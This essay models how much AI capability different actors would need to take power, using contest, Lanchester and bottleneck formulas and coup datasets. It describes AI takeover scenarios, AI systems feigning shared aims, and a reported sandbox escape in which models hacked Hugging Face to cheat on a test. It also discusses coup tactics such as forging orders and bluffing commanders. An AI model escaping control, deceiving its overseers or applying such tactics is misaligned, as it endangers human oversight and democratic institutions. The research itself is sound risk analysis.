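# How an actor's starting resources change the AI capability needed to seize power

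## What taking power with AI means, and who might try

People, or AI systems themselves, might use advanced AI to take control of a state or of the world. Tests of AI systems usually measure what a system can do, but whether that would be enough to seize power also depends on who controls the system, because some people start with much more force, money, political authority and support than others.

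Whether an actor could seize a state with a given AI model depends partly on the resources the actor starts with. Five actors might try with the same model. The first is a lone person with basic technical training, a laptop and an ordinary subscription. The second is the head of a leading AI company, who controls the computers the model runs on and can use versions that outsiders never see. The third is a general who commands several thousand soldiers. The fourth is a sitting head of government, who gives lawful orders, appoints and dismisses officials and, in many countries, can declare an emergency. The fifth is the AI system acting for itself, with no human backer and only the access that people have given it or that it can obtain.

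A person acting alone would need an AI system to supply nearly everything for a takeover, including the force. A general who already commands troops might need only a good plan and some way of keeping other units in their barracks. The question is how much the AI capability needed for a takeover falls as the actor's starting resources grow. The answer affects whether tests for dangerous capabilities should specify who deploys a system and what they already control.

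These five actors come from separate bodies of work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage a coup with AI. The careers charity 80,000 Hours describes the same three groups in *AI-enabled power grabs*, but it bases its article largely on Forethought's paper, so the agreement is not independent evidence. The lone person appears mostly in research on biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the self-directed AI system appears mostly in research on loss of control over AI.

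Forethought starts from the premise that even dictators have needed soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and workers to keep the economy going, and that any of these people can refuse. AI could weaken that check by replacing them with systems loyal to one leader, by serving someone in secret, or by giving a few people abilities that nobody else has. Forethought's analysis concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. In April 2025, it said AI would have to become far more capable than it was then to notably raise the risk of coups.

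### Where AI stands in late 2026

A few companies hold the strongest models. When Forethought wrote, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one such model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. People inside and outside the two companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

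Unreleased models can still do a lot of work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of one for coding and agentic work. The company calls it Model 2 and did not intend to release it. In agentic work, an AI system carries out complex tasks with little or no human oversight, using tools and acting on its surroundings.

Agents have improved quickly. In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) judged that agents could not yet operate on their own for as long as escaping human control would require. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw, broke into the systems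 of another AI company, Hugging Face, and took information that helped them cheat on the test. The break-in was serious, but it fell far short of seizing a state.

### Takeover by people and takeover by AI

A takeover means gaining control of a state, or of the world, that others can no longer reverse by ordinary means such as elections, court rulings or dismissal. For example, a general who seizes the capital has taken over the state if he still governs a year later because no court, parliament or rival unit can remove him, but not if he surrenders after a weekend.

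In a takeover of the world, a government, company or AI system would be so far ahead in weapons and industry that no other country or alliance could refuse its demands. Forethought argues that a successful coup in the country leading AI development (the United States at the time of writing, possibly China later) could give the coup's leaders effective control of everyone else. This would also require that rapid AI progress had already put that country far ahead of its rivals.

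Whether a takeover counts as human or AI depends on who holds power afterwards, regardless of who did the work. In a human takeover, a person or small group uses AI to gain power and holds it afterwards. For example, a company head might come to rule by using a private army that AI systems built and run. In an AI takeover, AI systems end up in power against human wishes. For example, a system might copy itself to computers its developers cannot reach and block every attempt to shut it down until nobody can dislodge it. Some cases would change category over time. Forethought describes one in which people stage a successful coup with AI systems that are only pretending to share their aims, and the systems later take power from them.

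MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, treat takeover by AI and takeover by people using AI as separate problems. They expect the second to arise earlier, because AI could more easily take over on behalf of willing people who already have "a significant initial stock of power". An actor's starting resources are this stock, which includes any force, command, office, money, computing power, access to models, information, allies and legitimacy the actor has before the attempt. The general's starting resources include the brigade and the soldiers' habit of obeying orders.

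### Thresholds, uplift and tests

The capability threshold is the least AI capability that gives a specified actor a specified chance of a specified outcome. For example, it could be the capability of the weakest AI system that gives a general with one brigade a one-in-ten chance of taking over a particular state. The threshold would be different for a lone person, or for taking over the world. AI companies use similar terms more loosely. Their safety policies name capability levels that require stronger safeguards, and these levels may or may not refer to a particular actor.

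CSIS explains the idea with ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible for a given actor, and the ladder is everything the actor can use to reach it. A state or a criminal organisation already has many of the rungs, and AI adds some of the missing ones. CSIS applies this metaphor to cyberattacks, biology, and nuclear and military systems. It fits political takeover less well, because some of a plotter's resources are people, who can change sides during the attempt.

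Uplift is the improvement in an actor's performance from using an AI system, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. The word covers good and bad gains alike, though safety researchers mostly care whether the gain creates or increases a risk, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes to measure uplift as a ratio:

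U = (performance of the person with AI) ÷ (performance of the person alone)

A value of 1 means that the AI system made no difference, and a value of 5 means that performance rose fivefold.

The ratio is convenient for comparing studies, but it can mislead when actors start from very different positions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises a lone person's chance of taking over a state from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, and a general's from 10% to 20%. The lone person's uplift is 10 and the general's is only 2. But the general's chance has risen by ten percentage points and the lone person's by nine in a million, so the model adds about eleven thousand times as much risk when the general uses it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) makes a similar point about biological weapons. States may get less relative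 uplift because they can already do so much, but even a modest improvement could matter more when they combine it with specialists, private data and advanced laboratories.

When an AI system acts alone, there is no person to measure without AI, so the ratio has no denominator. Researchers have to assess directly what the system can achieve from its starting position.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could enable or carry out serious harm. Some of these tests measure uplift, which is how much access to AI improves people's performance. In one randomised trial that Chan and colleagues review, 153 participants attempted laboratory tasks modelled on parts of the process for making a virus, and access to mid-2025 models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete them. In a 2026 study of computer-based biology tasks, however, novices using language models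 were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. This suggests that AI has helped much more with computer-based analysis than with laboratory work, although the two studies tested different tasks and their figures are not directly comparable. Other evaluations, such as the cybersecurity test that OpenAI's models escaped, measure what a model can do by itself.

### Capability, propensity and opportunity

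An AI system that could help someone seize power might never do so. Bengio and colleagues argue that people would lose control of an AI system only if it had sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gave it the access and opportunity to cause harm. With a small change, the same division applies to people using AI. Capability is what the system can do, propensity is what it tends to do, and opportunity is what its holder's position allows.

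An AI system's opportunity to act alone depends on how critical the systems around it are, what it can access, and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing could try to create new computing resources for itself, but a customer service chatbot could not. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* noted that the capabilities needed to undermine human control would vary with the setting and the safeguards.

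When the actor is human, more than one propensity matters. The person must be willing to try, and the model and anyone else whose help they still need must comply. Most people in any of these positions would never try, and those who would are probably worse than average. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* predicts that they would have more "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness).

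| Actor | Whose propensity matters | What the actor's position allows |
|---|---|---|
| Lone person | The person's, and the public model's tendency to refuse | A public account and whatever the person can buy |
| Head of an AI company | The executive's, the staff's, and that of models the company itself trains | Unreleased models, large amounts of computing power, authority over staff |
| General | The general's, the soldiers', and that of any military AI | Command of troops and weapons |
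| Head of government | The leader's, the officials', and that of any AI in government | Lawful orders, appointments, emergency powers |
| AI system acting for itself | The system's | The access and permissions it has, plus any it can obtain |

The division is not exact. CSIS points out that a model's performance varies with the tools, time and expertise that users bring to it. A company head with a vast data centre may therefore get more out of the same model than an individual subscriber can. An actor's position can also change the model's propensity to help. Forethought notes that employees at AI companies can use "helpful-only" versions with few safety guardrails, and expects that chief executives could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access to later systems.

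Even so, the three terms help explain the Hugging Face incident. The models had the capability to find and exploit an unknown flaw. According to OpenAI's account, they had a propensity to cheat on a test and showed no sign of trying to gain lasting power. Their opportunity came from a testing environment that failed to contain them. A general using equally capable models would give them a different propensity and a much larger opportunity.

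### Why the choice of actor matters

A capability threshold set for one kind of actor may be too high for another. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons, Bengio and colleagues report. Novices are a reasonable concern because there are so many of them and a public release reaches them all at once. But if a general needs less help from AI than a novice does, safeguards triggered at the novice's threshold will come too late to guard against the general. Withholding a model from the public may not be enough either. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. The head of the company still has access to the model, and the risk from the system itself remains.

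Some researchers already want tests to distinguish between actors. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting uplift separately for different groups of users and levels of expertise, and CSIS wants tests to compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without a model. These categories suit weapons better than coups. A "state" here is a government that might build a bomb or a pathogen, so the category does not fit a president or general who turns one part of the state against the rest very well. The closest match is Chan and colleagues' insider, who can get past the checks that stop everyone else.

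## How the capability threshold depends on what an actor already has

The capability threshold, C(R, O, D, p), depends on the actor's starting resources R, the actor's desired outcome O, the opposition D, and the required chance of success p. Changing any of these can change the threshold, even if the AI model stays the same. For example, a general might need a less capable model to take over a small state than a large one, or to act while half the army is abroad rather than when all of it is at home. He would also need a less capable model if he were willing to act on a one-in-ten chance of success.

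The capability threshold has a close precedent in research on war. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) measure how easy an attack is by the smallest investment that would let an attacker expect a given degree of success against a defender who has invested a given amount (*How does the offense-defense balance scale?*). The capability threshold also holds the attacker's resources fixed, and is the smallest amount of AI capability the attacker would need to expect that degree of success.

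Garfinkel and Dafoe's work also shows why a threshold should come with a description of the opposition. An earlier definition treated the balance between attack and defence as a fixed ratio, so that if $3 million of attacking forces could just overcome $1 million of defences, $6 million could just overcome $2 million. Their counterexample is a country building a wall along its border. An attacker can go round a wall that covers half the border, so doubling the spending to close the gap makes the country much more than twice as hard to overcome.

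Nobody has measured the capability threshold for taking over a state. The three models below illustrate how it could depend on an actor's starting resources, and all their inputs are invented.

### A contest between two sides

A contest success function is a formula that calculates each side's chance of winning a contest from what all sides put into it. The economist Gordon Tullock used a simple one to study competition for government favours. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that such functions can also describe battles, election campaigns, strikes and lawsuits. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest Success Functions*, derived the formula from a few general assumptions, chiefly that the outcome between two contestants does not depend on what third parties do.

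With a multiplier added for AI, the attacker's chance of success is:

p = (aR)^m / ((aR)^m + D^m)

R stands for the attacker's resources and D for the defenders'. AI multiplies the attacker's resources by a, so a value of 1 means AI makes no difference. The exponent m describes how decisive an advantage is. When m is close to zero, the outcome is nearly random, and when m is very large, the stronger side almost always wins. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) calls contests with a low m "noisy".

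To find the multiplier an actor needs, divide the attacker's chance by the defenders' chance:

p/(1 − p) = (aR/D)^m

Then take the m-th root of both sides and solve for a:

a = (D/R) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/m)

For an even chance, p/(1 − p) equals 1, so m has no effect and the multiplier is D/R. An actor who starts with 1% of all the resources on both sides needs a multiplier of 99. An actor with 10% needs 9, one with 30% needs about 2.3, and one with 45% needs about 1.2. AI that doubled an actor's resources would therefore be more than enough for the actor with 45%, not quite enough for the one with 30%, and far too little for those with 10% or 1%.

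The exponent m affects the multiplier an actor needs when the required chance of success is not one half. If m is 1, the actor with 10% of the resources needs a multiplier of 81 for a 90% chance, but already has a 10% chance without any AI. If m is 2, the same actor needs a multiplier of 27 for a 90% chance and 3 for a 10% chance. A higher m means a more decisive contest, which makes near certainty easier to reach and a small chance harder to get. A plotter reckless enough to act on a small chance may therefore prefer a confused situation, while a cautious one may not.

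An actor's starting share also depends on what they are trying to take over. Suppose a president controls 45% of the power within a country that holds 20% of the world's power. The president's starting share is 45% for a takeover of the state but only 9% for a takeover of the world. With a multiplier of 4 and m equal to 1, a direct attempt to take over the world would have a 28% chance of success. Taking over the country first would have a 77% chance, and taking over the world from there would have a 50% chance, so the two steps together would have a 38% chance. Forethought's scenario, in which a coup in the leading AI country gives its leaders control of everyone else, has the same two steps.

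Among other simplifications, the formula assumes that both sides commit everything they have, but defenders usually need some of their resources for other things. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith observe in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders often gain on richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into the fight, at least when conflict is not too decisive. If the actor with 10 units commits all of them and the defenders commit only 30 of their 90, the multiplier it needs for an even chance falls from 9 to 3.

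The formula also assumes that nobody changes sides, but a coup depends heavily on which side soldiers and officials expect to win. If 10 of the defenders' 90 units joined the plotter, the multiplier would fall from 9 to 4. The possibility of a stand-off raises the multiplier, because a plotter who only avoids defeat has not seized power. Jia and colleagues describe a version of the formula that adds a constant to allow for contests that nobody wins. With m equal to 1 and a constant of 20 units, the multiplier rises from 9 to 11.

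An actor with no resources at all has nothing for AI to multiply, so the formula gives that actor no chance however capable the AI is. Hirshleifer thought it unrealistic that a side with nothing must lose everything, and proposed an alternative based on the difference between the two sides instead of their ratio:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(D − R)))

In the difference formula, k measures how much each extra unit matters. With k equal to 0.04, an actor who commits nothing against 100 units of defence still has about a 2% chance. Hirshleifer expected the ratio formula to suit battles on open ground where both sides are well informed, and the difference formula to suit conflicts with refuges and imperfect information. Coup plotters work in secret and their opponents are often unsure whom to trust, so the difference formula may describe a coup better. In both formulas, the multiplier needed for an even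 chance is D/R.

### Quality against numbers

The ratio formula treats a force with twice the quality and a force with twice the numbers as equally strong. In some kinds of fighting, numbers count for more. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled a battle in which every unit can aim at any enemy unit. Each side then loses units at a rate equal to the number of enemy units times their effectiveness. If the attackers have R units of effectiveness q, and the defenders have D units of effectiveness s, the losses are:

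dR/dt = −sD and dD/dt = −qR

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that qR² − sD² stays constant throughout the battle. The attackers win if it is positive, because they cannot reach zero before the defenders do, and the defenders win if it is negative. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness times the square of its numbers. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives the example of a force that is three times as effective as its opponent but loses because it is outnumbered two to one. It would have to be four times as effective to break even.

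Under the square law, the actor with 10% of the units, who is outnumbered nine to one, needs a quality advantage of 81, compared with 9 under the ratio formula. The actor with 1% needs an advantage of 9,801, the actor with 30% needs about 5.4, and the actor with 45% needs about 1.5. The actor with 1% therefore needs an advantage 6,561 times as large as the actor with 45% does, compared with 81 times as large under the ratio formula.

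The result depends on whether AI improves the actor's existing units or adds new ones. The figure of 81 applies if AI makes the 10 existing units fight better. If AI instead adds autonomous drones that each fight as well as a soldier, the actor needs 80 of them to match the defenders' 90 units, which is only a ninefold increase in numbers. An AI system that can cheaply build and run many ordinary weapons could therefore help an outnumbered plotter more than one that greatly improves a few.

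An actor can also win with lower-quality forces if it keeps the defenders from fighting together. MacKay shows that splitting an enemy into N equal parts and fighting them one after another divides the enemy's strength by N. If the actor with 10 units could fight the 90 defenders in nine groups of 10, the required quality would fall from 81 to 9. It would also fall to 9 if 60 of the 90 defenders never left their barracks. A general might therefore gain more from AI that jams communications or forges orders than from AI that improves his own troops' aim.

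Real battles fit the square law poorly. MacKay reports that attempts to fit more flexible versions to past battles have produced widely varying exponents, so these models are little use for predicting a particular battle. Kirkpatrick (2021), in *How Important are Superior Numbers?*, analysed battles of the American Civil War and concluded that the number of units a side has matters less than their ability to get into action and inflict losses. Horwood, MacKay and Price, in *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat*, examined data from the Battle of Britain, the Pacific air war and the Korean War, and found no square law. Massing aircraft brought no tactical advantage, and defenders who could hide part of their force did better than expected from their numbers.

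MacKay also describes a case that resembles a small force with very advanced weapons. When a few highly effective units face a crowd, they find targets easily, while most of the crowd cannot bring its weapons to bear. In the early stages, their strength may depend on numbers times effectiveness, without the square, so a ninefold advantage in effectiveness could be enough to win that part of the battle. The larger force may still win later. The 81 is best read as a warning that quality can be a poor replacement for numbers, and not as the advantage a force outnumbered nine to one would likely need.

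Lanchester's battle also has no element of chance. Hirshleifer points out that it corresponds to the ratio formula with an infinitely large m, where the stronger side is certain to win, so there is no separate capability threshold for a one-in-ten chance of winning. In the model, nobody surrenders, deserts or refuses to fire.

### Bottlenecks

In both the contest formula and the square law, an actor can make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another, but in practice this is often impossible. For example, a billionaire who wants to command an army may find that no amount of money gets the troops to obey.

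Carter Musheno's metaphor of ladders and gates, written for CSIS, fits this problem better. The rungs of the ladder are what an actor has, and the height of the gate is how difficult the outcome is to achieve, regardless of how much harm it would do. AI can add only some of the missing rungs. For example, it may explain how to enrich uranium, but the actor still needs centrifuges.

Suppose a takeover needs 10 units each of money, access and skill, and an actor who falls short in any of them fails. AI of level a adds a units of skill, a/2 units of money and a/4 units of access. It adds the most skill because much skilled work consists of thinking and writing, and the least access because people and institutions control who gets in. Two actors start with the same total units across the three resources.

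| Actor | Money | Access | Skill | Total | AI level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 10 | 9 | 2 | 21 | 8 |
| Outsider | 10 | 1 | 10 | 21 | 36 |

The insider is short of 1 unit of access and 8 units of skill. AI of level 4 would supply the access, but the skill requires level 8, so the insider's threshold is 8. The outsider is short only of access, by 9 units. Each level of AI adds a quarter of a unit of access, so the outsider's threshold is 36. That is four and a half times the insider's, even though their resources add up to the same total.

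In the example, one more unit of access would lower the outsider's threshold from 36 to 32, but no amount of extra skill would lower it. More access would not help the insider until the shortage of skill had shrunk. A test that measured only how much skill an AI system adds would show a large benefit for the insider but would not reveal that the outsider still cannot get in.

Real bottlenecks are rarely this strict, because people can trade one resource for another. Suppose the outsider has 20 units of money instead of 10, and can buy a unit of access for two units of money, perhaps by bribing officials. The extra money alone would leave the threshold at 36, but using it to buy access lowers the threshold to 8. AI of that level adds 4 units of money and 2 of access, so the outsider can spend 14 units of money on 7 more units of access and still have the 10 units of money that the takeover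 requires. The threshold for a wealthy outsider therefore depends heavily on how easily money buys access.

The bottleneck model leaves out chance and active opponents. An actor either has enough or does not, and the requirements stay at 10 whatever anyone else does. The model is most useful for identifying what a particular actor lacks and least useful for judging whether an actor who meets all the requirements would win.

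### When AI replaces resources and when it multiplies them

AI substitutes for a resource when it supplies something the actor would otherwise need to have, and complements the actor's existing resources when it makes them more productive. This difference largely determines whether a new model helps weak or strong actors more.

The ratio formula shows this when m is 1 and the two sides have 100 units of resources in total. One AI system doubles the actor's resources, as a complement would. Another adds 20 units regardless of how much the actor has, as a substitute would.

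| Starting resources, and chance without AI | Chance if AI doubles resources | Chance if AI adds 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 17.5% |
| 10% | 18% | 25% |
| 30% | 46% | 42% |
| 45% | 62% | 54% |

Doubling an actor's resources helps the strongest actor more than the weakest, raising their chances by 17 percentage points and one point respectively. Adding 20 units helps the weakest actor more, with a gain of 16.5 points compared with 9 for the strongest. The gain from doubling peaks for an actor who starts with about 41% of the resources, because those with more have less room to improve.

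Starting resources lower the threshold in both cases. To have an even chance, the actor with 1% would need a substitute that adds 98 units, compared with 80 for the actor with 10%, 40 for the actor with 30%, and 10 for the actor with 45%. Substitution narrows the difference between weak and strong actors, but it does not make the weak actor's threshold lower than the strong one's. For that to happen, AI would have to be more useful to weak actors for some other reason, such as providing an ability that strong actors had no use for.

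Biology provides examples of both. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The model made up for some of the training they lacked. In another project, researchers used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of them, and 16 worked. The project needed expert researchers, specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening, so a novice with the same AI could not have repeated it.

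AI and existing resources look more like complements in the case of nuclear weapons. CSIS cites an argument by David Allison and Stephen Herzog that AI could lower technical barriers for states that already have scientists, industry or civilian reactors. AI could help such a state buy parts or arrange its centrifuges, but help with arranging centrifuges is useless to an ordinary person who has none.

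In a political takeover, AI can replace some of the resources an actor lacks and complement those the actor already has. An AI system that plans the movement of a brigade can replace a capable staff officer, which is useful to a general whose staff would refuse to help. The same plan is useless to a lone person without a brigade. As long as AI mostly supplies thinking, it will complement soldiers, money and public office. If it could also supply force, by building and running its own weapons, it would begin to replace the resources that the general has and the lone person lacks.

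### When the defenders have AI too

So far only the attacker has had AI. If AI also multiplies the defenders' resources by b, the ratio formula becomes:

p = (aR)^m / ((aR)^m + (bD)^m)

Solving it as before gives:

a/b = (D/R) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/m)

The right-hand side is unchanged, but it now gives the capability lead the attacker needs instead of the level. The actor with 10% still needs a 9 for an even chance, so AI must multiply the actor's resources nine times as much as it multiplies the defenders'. If AI makes the defenders five times as effective, the attacker needs a multiplier of 45. If both sides use equally good AI equally well, a/b is 1 and the attacker's chance is the same as it would be without AI, however capable the models become.

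The square law works the same way, with a required lead of 81. In the bottleneck example, suppose defenders' AI of level b raises each requirement by the amount that AI of level b would add to the attacker's holdings. The insider then needs AI of level b + 8, and the outsider needs b + 36. The lead here is a difference rather than a ratio, but in all three models, better AI makes a takeover easier only if the attacker's AI pulls ahead of the defenders'.

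A lone person using a public model would usually have no lead over the police, the army or software companies, because they can use the same model and may have better ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best downloadable model six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index of cyber capability in October 2026. On a more general index, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap in cyber capability at four to seven months.

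These figures give the lead in months, and there is no known way to convert months into a multiplier. They also leave out unreleased models that only a few people inside AI companies can use, so a company head's lead over the public could be larger. A short lead might be enough for a cyberattack that takes days, but defenders could catch up during a takeover that takes years.

The level of AI can still matter when neither side has better AI than the other. In the ratio formula, multiplying both sides' resources by the same factor leaves their chances of winning unchanged, but in Hirshleifer's difference formula it widens the gap between them, which helps the stronger side. With k equal to 0.04, an attacker with 40 units facing 60 has a 31% chance. If AI doubles both, the attacker's chance falls to 17%. Under that formula, giving everyone the same AI would protect a government that starts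 out ahead of the plotters and hurt one that starts out behind.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found that equal growth on both sides can first help attackers and then defenders. In their model of hacking, a system has a fixed number of unknown flaws, and each side finds some of them at random. The attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. The expected number is:

A × (N − D) / N

An attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has not found. If a system has 10 flaws and each side finds 1 at random, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. That average rises to 2.5 if each side finds 5, then falls to 0.9 if each finds 9 and to zero if each finds all 10. AI that searches for flaws could therefore make a government's computers easier to break into for a time, even if the government and its enemies had the same model, and later make them much safer.

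Some requirements, such as the knowledge needed to fly a drone or draft a decree, do not rise when others get AI. To meet them, an actor needs AI that reaches a certain level of capability, and having better AI than others does not help further.

### Whether power fits on one scale

Adding together a brigade, a bank balance and a legal right to declare an emergency gives a total with little meaning. If resources cannot be added up, neither the claim that an actor has "10% of the total" nor the multipliers calculated from it have a clear meaning.

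Military researchers face the same difficulty with far simpler inputs. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that investment in an invasion could be measured in money, military capability or lost national wellbeing, and that no measure is best for every purpose. MacKay criticises a common practice of counting each tank as a fixed number of soldiers. If a tank counts as 30 soldiers, 1,000 soldiers and 20 tanks become 1,600 units. Squaring that figure overstates the force's strength under Lanchester's model by more than half, because it squares the tanks' quality as well as the numbers.

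The objection holds for the multipliers, which is one reason to treat them only as illustrations. It doesn't hold for the capability threshold itself, because defining the threshold requires describing the actor's resources but not adding them up. The insider and the outsider in the bottleneck example have different thresholds because their resources can't be combined into one meaningful number.

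Comparing some actors doesn't require a single scale. If two generals face the same opposition and have the same resources, except that one has an extra brigade, that general's threshold should be no higher than the other's. Comparing a general with a company head is harder because each has something the other lacks. It requires working out what each is missing and how much of that AI could supply.

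AI capability does not fit neatly on one scale either. A system may be excellent at hacking but poor at persuasion, or the reverse. The insider might need only hacking and a politician only persuasion, so "the least capability" may be a short list of combinations that would each be enough.

Even the two generals are hard to compare, because they rarely face the same opposition. A ruler who fears a coup will watch the general with the extra brigade more closely, and may station a rival force nearby. If these precautions more than offset the extra brigade, the stronger general could need more help from AI than the weaker one.

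## What coups show about starting position

Hundreds of people have tried to seize a state by coup since 1950, and roughly half succeeded. The rulers they faced knew which officers were dangerous and took precautions, so the record shows how different starting positions fared against real opposition. Nearly all of these attempts happened before advanced AI existed, so they are evidence of how much a starting position helps without it.

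### Insiders and outsiders

*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) covers 477 attempted military coups from 1950 to 2017. Officers who belonged to the political elite succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, compared with 29% for other officers.

The researchers counted an event as a coup attempt if officers of the regular armed forces openly and unconstitutionally tried to replace the sitting executive. They started with lists from two earlier datasets, searched newspaper archives for missing attempts, and used press reports and scholarly work to identify who led each one. They left out mutinies by soldiers who did not want power, attempts with civilian leaders, and some events whose plotters they could not identify. They counted an attempt as a success if the plotters held power for ten days, which is a much lower bar than a takeover, so a junta that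 fell to a rival a month later would still count.

Albrecht and colleagues classified coup leaders by whether they already had a share in political power. They counted defence ministers, chiefs of staff, heads of the army, navy or air force, and members of a ruling junta as elite officers, who led 191 of the attempts. They counted all other leaders as combat officers, who led 286.

Albrecht and colleagues classify coups by the leader's political position rather than rank, because many developing countries have promoted so many officers that a colonel or general may have no political influence. In Egypt in 1952, Colonel Nasser led a coup whose plotters included General Naguib. It counts as a combat-officer coup because Nasser was a political outsider. When he pushed Naguib aside in 1954, he was still a colonel but sat on the ruling junta, so that was an elite coup. Such cases are common. When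 Albrecht and colleagues compared their data with political scientist Erica De Bruin's dataset, which is coded by rank, they found 49 combat-officer coups with a general among the plotters and 40 elite coups without one.

Success rates by rank show a similar pattern, however. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) covers 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, of which 238 (51%) succeeded. Singh divided them into coups from the top of the army (usually led by generals), the middle (majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels) and the bottom (captains, junior officers and enlisted men). Coups from the middle and bottom accounted for 197 of the attempts. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, reports Singh's finding that the chance of success rises with the rank of the ringleaders. The two studies cover many of the same coups, so their agreement is more a check that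 the result does not depend on how one defines an insider than a replication.

This difference is not visible in the overall success rate. Powell and Thyne, in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, found 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. They included attempts by civilians inside the state as well as soldiers, and plotters had to hold power for only seven days to count as successful. The overall rate also depends on the dataset. Albrecht and colleagues report a success rate of 49% in Powell and Thyne's updated list and 40% (210 of 530 attempts) in Marshall and Marshall's over the same years.

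More than two-thirds of the 457 coups in Powell and Thyne's dataset took place in Africa and the Americas, and only 12 in Europe. The dataset therefore provides little evidence about rich, stable democracies, where even a chief of staff's chance of success might be far below 76%.

### Battles, elections and coordination

Why insiders do better depends on why coups succeed. Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968) is the best-known account that treats a coup as a kind of battle. In this account, secrecy, speed, intelligence and tactical skill matter most, and the more competent side is likely to win. If that is right, insiders succeed because they have more or better forces.

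Singh objects that the two sides in a coup do not behave like armies at war. Both want to rule the country intact, so they avoid heavy fighting, and the losing side usually surrenders or flees. He also notes that coups by mid-ranking officers succeed less often than coups by generals, even though mid-ranking officers directly command the fighting units.

Singh interviewed officers from both sides of coups in Ghana. Orbach reports that most told Singh they had joined whichever side they thought would win, to protect themselves and their soldiers, and that their own political beliefs had little to do with the choice. This fits poorly with another account, in which a coup is a violent election that the plotters win if enough officers and politicians support their cause.

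Singh concludes that a coup is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*). An officer may be promoted for joining a winning coup or executed for joining a losing one, so his beliefs about his colleagues matter more to his decision than his opinion of the president.

Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, use a standard model of this situation. The government falls if the share of officers who join is at least θ, which measures the government's strength. Each officer who joins gains b if the coup succeeds and loses k if it fails. If P is the chance of success, joining is worthwhile when:

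P × b > (1 − P) × k, or P > k/(b + k)

Suppose that θ is 0.4, so the plotters need 40% of the officers. If every officer expects the others to join, they all join and the coup succeeds. If every officer expects the others to stay in barracks, they all stay and it fails. The government's strength alone therefore does not determine the outcome.

The model gets a single answer by giving each officer slightly different private information about the government's strength. When that information is very precise, an officer who is undecided has no idea whether few or many of his colleagues will join, and treats every turnout as equally likely. If the strongest government that a coup can topple has strength θ*, he sees a chance of 1 − θ* that enough people will join. He is undecided only if that chance equals k/(b + k), which gives:

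θ* = b/(b + k)

If an officer would lose three times as much from a failed coup as he would gain from a successful one, θ* is 0.25. The government with a strength of 0.4 therefore survives, even though the officers could overthrow it if they trusted one another to act. If the gain equals the loss, θ* is 0.5 and the same government falls, with no change in anyone's weapons.

A chief of staff starts a coup with an advantage. When he telephones the regional commanders and tells them the army has taken charge, they have reason to think that the other commanders are hearing and believing the same thing. If a captain made the same calls, the commanders would expect him to fail. Singh calls the senior officer's technique "making a fact", according to *Seizing Power* (Sutton 2016), a review of Singh's book. The plotters bluff commanders into thinking that most of the army has already joined them,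 and the commanders then make it true by joining. Plotters rush to the radio station for the same reason. Singh advises them to use the broadcast to say that the coup has already succeeded, rather than to justify it.

### When authority beats firepower

The clearest case of authority defeating force comes from Japan. In February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers assassinated political and military leaders and occupied large parts of central Tokyo. For the first few hours, the generals who sympathised with them had the advantage over those who did not. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Even the rebels regarded his authority as divine, and within days their troops had deserted. Orbach uses the case to dispute Singh's view that ideology and civilians matter little during a coup. The officers were still trying to guess what the others would do, but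 their shared beliefs about the emperor made the answer obvious.

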